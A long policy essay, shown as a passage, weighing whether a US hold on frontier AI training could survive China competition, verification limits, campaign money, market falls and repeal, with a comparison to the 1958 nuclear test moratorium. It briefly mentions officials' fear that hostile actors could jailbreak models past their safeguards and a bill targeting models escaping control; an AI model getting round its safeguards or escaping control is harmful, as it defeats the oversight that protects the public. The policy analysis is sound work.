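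Epoch's comparison covers only models that outsiders can test, so it misses those that companies withhold. While Anthropic was withholding Mythos, the American lead was probably longer than the public scores suggested. A general index also hides differences between skills. In late June, Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported that two security evaluations had found that Chinese systems matched the best American models on cybersecurity. That finding is hard to reconcile with Washington's alarm that month over the cyber skills of the newest American models, unless the evaluators had compared only models they could access.

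The table shows what would remain of the lead if American progress stopped completely and China continued at its usual pace.

| Length of hold | Lead of 4 months | Lead of 7 months | Lead of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 2.6 months ahead | 5.6 months ahead | 10.6 months ahead |
| Six months | 2 months behind | 1 month ahead | 6 months ahead |
| Two years | 20 months behind | 17 months behind | 12 months behind |

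These figures probably exaggerate the loss, because Chinese developers would have less to copy once American ones stopped. In Gan's model, a six-month lead lasts twice its original length. At that ratio, a seven-month lead would last 14 months. Slowing down would also sacrifice less of the lead than stopping completely. American companies working at three quarters of their normal speed for a year would lose three months. Amodei relies on this point when he argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, as quoted in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

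If the United States held for two years and China ignored the hold, China would end up ahead on any of the figures in the table. The China argument is therefore strong against a hold of that length, though weak against one of six weeks. Alignment researchers would need the longer hold if the alignment problem proves difficult.

But a country can trail on a capability index without being weaker. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gained most from past industrial revolutions by spreading new technology through their economies, not by inventing it first. On his account, a country could keep its AI at today's level and still grow stronger by using existing models in its factories and armed forces. But his cases come from steam, electricity and computing, and none of those technologies could design its own successor. If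 AI can, being first may matter much more than it used to.

The lead among American companies has changed hands repeatedly, which suggests that a developer can ordinarily fall behind and recover. A lead is most likely to become permanent when AI systems start to improve themselves quickly, which is also when most of the danger in Gan's sprint occurs. An official who wants to race because the winner will keep the lead forever is therefore proposing to go fastest when a mistake would do the most harm.

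### China's answer, and the problem of checking

Chinese commentators reacted with hostility to Amodei's September essay. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". He also quotes the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, which described the proposal as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". On 24 September, Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) reported Chinese experts' claim that Americans who want to slow AI development and those who refuse to are both trying to contain China.

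The complaint has some basis. Amodei wants American and allied companies to coordinate first and authoritarian governments to join later, and he reassures Americans that they would lose little of their advantage in a slowdown. Terms that win support in Washington by preserving the American lead will tend to lose support in Beijing for the same reason, which is the difficulty Putnam describes with his two tables.

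It is still unclear whether China would accept a limit that bound both countries equally. Xi prefers to talk about access to AI. In July he told a conference in Shanghai that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He also offered to help developing countries build up their own AI. The AI Plus plan that China's State Council published in August 2025 sets targets for how widely people and businesses use AI. The plan may mean that Beijing cares less about reaching superintelligence first than American officials assume, but Chinese companies have kept training stronger models.

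If China did agree to a hold, someone would have to verify its compliance. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and most plans for a hold allow the latter. Washington already has trouble tracking who uses American chips. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that in November the Commerce Department issued a rule that would require data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get a licence before supplying certain customers with advanced chips. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad.

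Officials who say that compliance cannot be verified are right for now, because Washington has no inspectors in Chinese data centres. Plan A assumes that both countries would let inspectors in, and nobody has tested whether either would. Chip controls could allow a longer hold by slowing China down. If they halved China's pace, a two-year American hold would use up 12 months of the lead instead of 24, so a China hawk could consistently favour both chip controls and a hold.

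### Officials delay two releases

Fear of hostile states makes officials want to race, but it can also make them want to keep a model off the market. In the spring of 2026, the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos alarmed officials in Washington, and agencies spent weeks negotiating an executive order under which companies could volunteer their strongest models for testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI both indicated support, according to Fortune (2026).

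Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but he called off the signing after speaking that morning and the night before to Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks, his former AI adviser. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he "didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead", according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that were trying to catch up with the two companies that supported testing.

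Twelve days later, Trump signed a similar order with the 90 days cut to 30, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The China argument had weakened the order but not stopped it. Under the signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models are dangerous enough to be covered. The text also states that nothing in that part of the order authorises a compulsory licence for developing or releasing a model.

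On 12 June the Commerce Department used a much stronger power, sending Anthropic an export-control directive that barred every foreign national, including the company's own foreign staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 is the version for general customers, with more safeguards. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

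The administration feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models, meaning trick them into ignoring their safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the letter gave no details and that officials had described only one narrow jailbreak, and only verbally. The company had seen the technique used to find a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Unnamed sources linked the order to fears about a group connected to China, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* treats that motive as unconfirmed.

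Less than two weeks later, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and its Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. A source told reporters that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. The company described the arrangement as voluntary but said it should not become the "long-term default", according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026).

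Trump's allies in technology were divided over the delays. Sacks said Trump had promised to win the race by favouring innovation and warned, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," Axios reports. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the intervention "hugely bearish" because investors might pay less for companies whose best products the government can delay. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, objected more to the lack of fixed rules than to regulation itself. Dean Ball, another former Trump adviser, argued that the country now had an informal licensing system with no consistent rules, according to Roytburg and Nolan.

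The Commerce Department withdrew its controls on 30 June, after 18 days. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited his department's evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and help write standards. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company also promised to give the government early access to future frontier models. Several outlets attributed the withdrawal to industry criticism and the fear of losing ground abroad, but officials did not confirm this.

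OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July, after government testing and what Altman called a "collaborative back and forth" (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). Exactly two weeks earlier, on 25 June, he had told staff that he hoped for a general release in a couple of weeks, so the protests do not seem to have shortened the delay. When a source described the outcome as a green light, a White House official replied that "No such permission is required or granted" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

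Officials had restricted access to finished models, and neither company had to stop training new ones. The episode is still relevant to a hold on scaling because it showed how quickly officials can act on evidence that outsiders cannot examine. Anthropic lost its best model for 18 days over a concern the government would not put in writing. A future official could as easily cite a secret Chinese training run as the reason to end a hold, and the companies and legislators who wanted to keep the hold would have little evidence to dispute the claim.

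### The White House since September

The heads of the leading companies called for a slower pace in September, but Trump refused. On 26 September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and compared warnings about AI to climate change and the Russia investigation, both of which he considers "hoaxes". He said the people calling for a slowdown wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He also opposed working with China on the technology, arguing that a leader does not open up to a rival.

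Yet the day before, the White House had announced an agreement with China to do a little of that. After Trump's summit with Xi, the two governments were to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what either side would have to disclose. The channel might stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway AI for an attack, but it doesn't limit training.

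The accord that Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI is voluntary and has no legal force. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, and the Associated Press described it as a way for the companies to police themselves. An auditor's report might help somebody else argue for a hold, but a company could sign the accord and still scale faster.

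Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has given the fullest account of what the administration wants from China. On 10 November he said the two countries would compare ways of testing advanced models before release, keep human judgment "firmly in command" and have no illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A verified hold would need shared testing methods, among other things, so the talks could be useful for one, though neither government has proposed it.

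Nine days later, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements". Business Standard reports that he then opposed any "robust" regulation, but Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) and a longer transcript in The Daily Jagran give the word as "globalist". Opposing "globalist" regulation would rule out international limits but not American ones. In both versions, he promised not to allow anything that would "control" or "stifle" the technology.

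Trump's position is not quite fixed, since he signed the June order 12 days after rejecting its predecessor. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) thinks major safety laws or global cooperation are unlikely before a serious incident. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Early in 2026 the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic loosen its limits on Claude and allow any lawful use. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. In late February Hegseth gave the company a deadline. He threatened to label it a supply-chain risk, which would push military contractors to drop it, or to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

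Anthropic did not give way. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon applied the label. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

This dispute was over how the military could use an existing model, not over scaling, and Anthropic was free to train stronger models throughout. It shows that security officials will punish a company for a limit they dislike, and that the company can survive it, as Anthropic did, making its record share sale nine months later.

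Officials would find it harder to force a company to train a new model than to force it to let them use an existing one. They could offer contracts, or threaten to give them to a rival. The Defense Production Act lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers', but no court has decided whether the government can use it to make a company build a model that the company's own staff consider unsafe. A company that resisted could probably delay an order in court for months, and its researchers might refuse to do the work. The government could more easily persuade a competitor that was still training.

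## Legislators, campaign money and elections

A hold written into law would cover every American developer, so officials who wanted a stronger model could not turn to a competitor that was still training. But Congress would have to pass the law, and its members would then have to defend it in successive elections.

### What legislators respond to

Donors can pay for advertisements that help or attack a legislator. Companies can promise her district a building project or take it elsewhere. Voters may vote against her if growth slows or share prices fall before an election. If she loses her seat, her successor can vote to end the hold without breaking a promise.

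AI companies get less political influence from the jobs they provide than a shipyard does, because a data centre takes many workers to build but few to run. Nicholas Garcia of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, wants companies to drop their "phony promises" about lasting jobs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026). A hold that stopped only training would also let construction continue.

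In 2026 many politicians came to see data centre projects as a liability. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in August 2026 he froze new grid connections for data centres. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called this a pause "in name only" and promised a moratorium on construction, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. She beat him in November, so a change of leaders can strengthen a restraint as well as end it.

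### The election calendar

William Nordhaus (1975) explained in *The Political Business Cycle* why a government might time its economic policy around elections. In his model, a government can reduce unemployment for a while by accepting higher inflation, much of which comes later. Voters judge the government on its record and remember recent months best. A government seeking re-election therefore fights inflation soon after taking office, so that voters have time to forget the lost jobs, and creates jobs just before the next election.

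Suppose, with invented numbers, that voters give each year of a term half as much weight as the year after it. In a four-year term, the first year counts for 7 percent of their judgment and the last for 53 percent. A president who expects a one-year hold to slow growth would lose the least support by starting it right after inauguration. Members of the House serve only two years, so even their first year counts for 33 percent. Any hold longer than two years has to last through a congressional election, and one longer than four also has to last through a presidential election.

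An incumbent facing an election also has a reason to end a hold. If investors expect a restart to raise profits, a summer announcement could lift share prices by November, while the more dangerous models might not exist until the following year.

The evidence for Nordhaus's theory is mixed. He found a marked pattern in three of the nine countries he studied, including the United States, but called the theory implausible for four others. Alesina and Roubini (1992), in *Political Cycles in OECD Economies*, tested 18 rich countries and generally rejected the theory for growth and unemployment. One reason may be that governments cannot control unemployment precisely enough to time a boom. But they can choose when to lift a ban, so the theory may fit a hold on AI scaling better than it fits the wider economy.

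Which problems voters notice first also matters. Texans saw the strain on their grid before they saw much benefit from AI, and Abbott imposed his freeze less than three months before the vote.

### Two networks of AI money

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists $25 million each from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The network has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. The network wants a single federal framework that would preempt state AI laws, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026).

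The network copied Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Sledge (2026) explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the method is to build a huge fund, punish a few opponents and reward friends in both parties. Other politicians may then avoid opposing the donors, even if the donors spend nothing on them.

Two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to oppose it. Anthropic gave the group's nonprofit arm $40 million in 2026, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*. Sledge reports that the company barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, though a gift for policy work can free other donations for campaigns. Amodei himself gave $1 million.

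Many of the advertisements had little to do with AI. One praised an Oregon congresswoman for standing up to drug companies and "fighting for local jobs", according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). A candidate who wins after such a campaign owes something to donors whose views on AI her voters have not endorsed.

The two networks fought mainly over state laws, safety reporting and federal oversight, and neither campaigned for a hold. Half of the $80 million raised by Public First's nonprofit came from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes stopping AI development. A legislator who voted for a long hold might therefore face well-funded opponents and have little money on her own side.

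### The Bores primary and the retreat

The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The law requires frontier developers to publish information about their safeguards and report safety incidents. Bores ran in the June Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan. Sledge counts $21.3 million in spending by the two networks for and against him. Think Big spent about $8 million of that trying to defeat him.

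Bores lost to Micah Lasher, 39 percent to 35, but AI money may not have decided the result. Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future, and the governor and the retiring congressman backed Lasher. A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million for Lasher, according to the newsletter HR NEWS (2026). The day before the vote, WKAR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) reported that the advertising seemed mainly to have made Bores better known.

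Leading the Future lost some of its support because of the victory. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees protested, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said in October that he would not give again.

Both networks then largely stayed out of the close races in November. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. HR NEWS reports that by 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in the bank. Critics of the industry say it had realised how unpopular its money was. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future said it preferred primaries because advertising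 there is more effective at making candidates known and shaping their views on AI. Both explanations may be true. The group says it will spend again in 2028.

Published totals differ because they count different things.

| Source | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Sledge | The two main networks, in primaries only | $50.7 million |
| Gage | All AI-focused super PACs' independent expenditures, as of 6 November | $72.3 million |
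| NDTV Profit | The two main networks over the whole campaign | At least $117 million |

An independent expenditure is money a group spends for or against a candidate without coordinating with a campaign. Gage splits the $72.3 million into $44.4 million from groups favouring regulation, including smaller ones that Public First does not control, and $27.9 million from the industry's side. NDTV Profit credits Public First with more than $63 million, by the group's own figures, and Leading the Future with at least $54 million. These larger figures may include spending that federal reports on independent expenditures leave out, such as money for state races or running costs.

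By either count, supporters of regulation spent more than opponents. Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the election, far more than either side spent.

Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First's. But Leading the Future had backed many candidates in safe seats, so its better record is weak evidence that it can persuade voters. Its backing also did not guarantee a winner's support. It spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, and he came out in favour of state AI regulations that its donors oppose.

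### The vote of 3 November

Democrats won control of Congress, taking Senate seats in Texas, Ohio and South Carolina. In South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024, two committees tied to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, but she still lost, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

In an NBC exit poll, 23 percent of voters called data centres a "crucial" factor in their vote for Congress and another 33 percent a "major" one. These answers probably overstate the effect, since a voter who would have chosen the Democrat anyway could still call the issue major. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy mattered more to voters. A Republican consultant quoted in McHugh, Sutton and colleagues' *Big Tech goes down with GOP* put the Iran war and its effects at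 home among the main causes of the result.

Most voters want AI to develop more slowly. In an October poll, 64 percent of adults said it was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said it was too fast. In a CNBC survey, 52 percent of registered voters wanted companies to pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passed rules, while 32 percent did not, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*.

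Support for a hold may weaken once it lets China gain ground. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few Americans wanted to stop AI altogether, and that most thought the United States must develop it faster than China. If China kept developing AI, a long hold would eventually force these people to choose between the hold and staying ahead. In a December 2025 poll reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, voters had to make a similar choice, and 8 in 10 preferred careful development while 2 in 10 preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. However, "careful" development is easy to agree with, and the question did not specify how far ahead China might get.

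### Opposing a data centre is not the same as opposing scaling

Voters can oppose a local data centre without having an opinion about AI training. In an August survey described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 65 percent of Americans opposed data centres in their communities. Asked why, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent the cost of utilities. Only 13 percent expressed broad distrust of AI or its industry.

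CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who think AI does more harm than good oppose local data centres, while those who expect it to help society are more open to them. But a company could answer many of the complaints about data centres by paying for its own power, using less water and building further from houses, none of which would limit the AI it trains there.

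Local votes also restrict scaling only indirectly. Voters sided against the industry on 40 of 41 local measures in November, but 21 of the measures that passed were in Ohio, and they ranged from outright bans to zoning and approval rules, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). Developers can build elsewhere and can train new models on the chips they already have. Praveen Agrawal, a banker interviewed by NDTV, expects data centres already under construction to keep model upgrades on track through 2028. UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction could put about 30 percent of the capacity planned for 2028 at risk, which would slow but not stop growth that year.

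A hold on training might not help people who live near a data centre, because the machines would keep running to serve customers. Politicians who won by promising lower electricity bills could lose interest in a hold that did not lower them.

### What investors feared on 5 November

The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.52 percent on 5 November and companies in the S&P 500 lost $3 trillion of value, according to The Straits Times' *Nasdaq posts biggest daily drop in 19 months*. Reports mostly blamed fears that Democrats would slow data centre construction.

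The timing suggests the election was only part of the cause. On 4 November, the day after the vote, the S&P 500 had its biggest percentage gain in three months. On 5 November, two Federal Reserve officials hinted that interest rates might rise, and the chip maker Qualcomm fell 9.5 percent after reporting disappointing sales of smartphone chips.

AI companies that depend on borrowing were already in trouble. Lee's *Investors wipe US$2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* reports that smaller data centre operators had found it harder to raise money since interest rates rose in late summer. The cost of insuring the debt of one of them, CoreWeave, reached a record, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). The Nasdaq had fallen by more than 500 points on four other days since mid-October.

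The pattern of losses suggests that investors feared a slowdown in construction more than a limit on training. Nvidia fell more than 9 percent and AMD fell 17 percent, while Amazon and Alphabet, which develop frontier models and already own many chips, each fell about 2.2 percent. A law that stopped training but allowed construction might distribute the losses differently.

### Could a falling market end a hold?

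An estimate in Axios puts about a third of American wealth in shares tied to AI, so a government has reason to worry about their price. Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek (2021) estimated in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* that people spend about 3.2 cents less each year for every dollar of share value they lose. If American households had owned all the shares that lost $3 trillion on 5 November, and prices had never recovered, spending would have fallen by about $96 billion a year, an unwelcome but bearable loss equal to roughly 0.3 percent of the American economy.

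A much larger fall could cause a recession. Based on the day's figures, S&P 500 companies were worth about $69 trillion before the drop. A lasting fall of 30 percent would erase about $21 trillion of that value and reduce spending by some $660 billion a year, or about 2 percent of the economy. Foreigners own some of the shares, which would reduce the American loss, but failing lenders and borrowers could add to it. The richest tenth of households own nearly nine tenths of household-owned shares, so most voters would feel the fall mainly through lost jobs.

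American economic growth may depend on AI spending. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of growth in the first half of 2025, though it made up only about 4 percent of the economy. He added that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries to grow. The United States imports many of the chips, so part of the spending supports jobs abroad. A hold on training alone would leave more of this investment in place than a ban on new data centres, which would remove it quickly.

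Trump has reversed a policy before when markets fell. In April 2025 he suspended most of his new tariffs a week after announcing them. However, he had imposed those tariffs on his own authority and could suspend them the same way. A president could not lawfully cancel a statute on his own.

Fear of being blamed for a market crash may keep legislators from passing a hold. Blair Levin, a former telecommunications official, told Broadband Breakfast that he expects an AI market bubble to burst. If Democrats had just passed an AI law, he said, they could get the blame whatever the real cause. If that law imposed a hold, their opponents could then campaign on lifting it.

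### Bills before Congress

Congress has already rejected one attempt to protect AI companies from regulation. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called the ban "too blunt", according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. The Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1. Support for regulation was weaker than the margin suggests, because even Ted Cruz, the ban's leading advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. But the vote showed how hard it was to take power from the states without offering federal rules in return.

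In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with AI laws his administration considered "onerous". Levin expects Democrats to refuse any broad preemption, and Trump to refuse any bill that leaves the state laws in place. Evan Swarztrauber, a Republican consultant, thinks a bill that preempts only safety-testing rules might pass. Such a bill would remove the state rules most closely related to a hold.

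Several proposals would go further than testing. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which is in committee, would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passed protections against AI's dangers. Companies would have a strong reason to support a weak safety law if it were enough to end the moratorium. The bipartisan Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence.

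Anthropic's draft bill is narrower. It would let the Commerce Department block a model only with an order from a federal judge, and only if officials could foresee the model soon causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. The bill would also override some state AI laws, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

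Amodei asks for more in his essay of 30 November. His five principles would require developers to assess risks before training or deploying powerful models, submit to tests and audits that could block unsafe ones, and give outside evaluators employee-like access. Developers would also have to meet safety standards before going on to more capable models, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build its successor, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). He compares this wait to a "control rod" that keeps a nuclear reaction from running away, as quoted in Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*.

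The wait would matter most if AI systems could build their successors quickly. Suppose that each new model could produce the next in 30 days and that older models couldn't help. Without a wait, a company could go through 12 generations in a year. A 60-day wait would cut that to four, and a 90-day wait to three. If models still took many months to build, the older ones could keep working during the wait and the company would lose little. Unlike Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait, a wait required by law would also slow Anthropic's American rivals.

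Casar thinks an AI slowdown is inadequate and wants superintelligence banned, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Trump could veto a bill for either approach until January 2029. To override him, many Republicans would have to vote for limits that he has promised to prevent.

### Why companies cannot safely agree among themselves

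Without a new law, companies that agree with each other to slow down risk violating the Sherman Act. Judges treat a bare agreement among competitors to restrict output as illegal without asking whether it did any good. A customer who proves that such an agreement harmed her can recover three times her loss.

Good intentions are a poor defence for an agreement to limit competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court answered that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that the society could not defend its rule by arguing that competition itself was unsafe. AI companies that agreed not to train stronger models before a set date would face much the same objection. A shared standard for safety tests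 would be easier to defend, since each company could go ahead as soon as it passed.

A Justice Department waiver would help only partly, because the department's promise not to prosecute does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and a later administration could withdraw it. Congress could grant a full exemption. It could also impose the limit itself, in which case companies would not need an agreement with their rivals. Companies may lobby together for such a law, because the courts generally protect joint petitions to government from antitrust claims.

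### How a statute could be undone

A hold written into law would be harder to undo than a company's promise, which the company can abandon quickly. Repeal would normally need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so 41 senators could block it. The same rule applies to passing a hold, and Leading the Future's spokesman told reporters that AI regulation cannot pass without those 60 votes.

Opponents of a hold could avoid needing 60 votes in the Senate by using a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority. Supporters of the ten-year ban used one for that reason. Provisions in a budget bill must have more than an incidental effect on the budget, so a plain repeal of a hold would probably not qualify, but opponents could try to tie federal money to looser rules.

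Regulations are easier to remove. If Congress let an agency set the limits on training, a new Congress and president could use the Congressional Review Act of 1996 to cancel the agency's recent rules with simple majorities in both chambers. The agency could not then issue substantially the same rule unless a later law allowed it. A president could also leave the statute in place and appoint officials who rarely enforced it.

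Federal preemption is a less obvious threat, because a legislator can vote to replace a state's limit on training with national reporting and audit requirements and still claim to support safety. To guard against this, Amodei wants any federal law to set minimum standards that states may exceed, although Anthropic's draft bill would override some state rules.

An expiry date would favor the hold's opponents. JOLT Digest, an online publication of Harvard's law and technology journal, explains that a law with a sunset clause ends unless legislators renew it. The clause may help a hold to pass, because wary legislators can treat it as a trial. But renewal would later require 60 Senate votes and the president's signature, so 41 senators, or a president with enough allies to sustain a veto, could end the hold. If the law expired a month before an election, legislators would have to vote on renewal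 when donors and anxious investors had the most influence over them. If it expired the spring after an election, they would have nearly two years before they next faced voters.

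## The American decision to resume nuclear testing

President Eisenhower announced the American moratorium on nuclear tests on his own authority in August 1958. No law protected it, so he or his successor could end it the same way. It lasted almost three years, although military leaders and the weapons laboratories wanted to end it for most of that time. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. The Soviet tests were not the only cause, because President Kennedy had been moving towards a restart since June.

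### A moratorium without inspectors

Fallout made nuclear tests unpopular around the world in the 1950s. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified documents with a short history (Burr and Montford, 2003). Eisenhower worried about his country's image, and in 1954 he told his advisers that people abroad saw Americans as "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". But the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that made nuclear weapons, believed the United States had to keep testing to stay ahead.

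The Soviet Union said in March 1958 that it had stopped testing. That summer, scientists from both sides agreed in Geneva that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect almost any test in the atmosphere. Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too. The year would begin on 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were due to open.

The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November. Eisenhower said this had released the United States from its promise, but he kept it anyway. The promise was easy to keep because American laboratories had just finished a long series of tests and the talks had barely begun.

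Underground tests were much harder to police, because a small explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. In 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough cavity might weaken its seismic signal about 300-fold. Edward Teller, who had directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, argued that such concealment made a complete ban unworkable, and conservative Republicans in the Senate insisted on a watertight inspection system. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, later agreed over dinner that Americans had made too much of the cavity theory, according to Glenn Seaborg, the chemist who ran the AEC under Kennedy (*Glenn T. Seaborg Oral History Interview*, 1964).

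Eisenhower's promise not to test expired at the end of 1959. On 29 December he declared that "we consider ourselves free to resume nuclear weapons testing," but said he would give notice first. *Memorandum from Seaborg to the File, August 23* quotes the declaration. The moratorium continued because a president who wanted to test still had to say so in public and take the blame. Eisenhower never announced a resumption. In a Gallup poll late in 1959, about three quarters of Americans wanted to extend the suspension.

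### Kennedy inherits the pressure

Kennedy took office in January 1961 and made one more attempt at a treaty, but the two sides disagreed on how many inspections to allow. The United States asked for 20 visits a year to the sites of suspicious tremors, and the Soviet Union eventually offered three. If there were 100 such tremors a year, ten of them secret tests, and a visit always revealed whether a tremor was a test, 20 random visits would catch at least one test about 90 percent of the time, and three visits about 27 percent. If only one of the tremors were a secret test, the chances would be 20 and 3 percent.

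There were no visits during the moratorium, which worried the people who wanted to end it. Kennedy repeatedly asked Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, whether the Soviet Union was testing. Dulles always had to answer that it was possible but he had no real evidence. Seaborg believed then, and still believed in 1964, that the Soviet Union probably was not testing.

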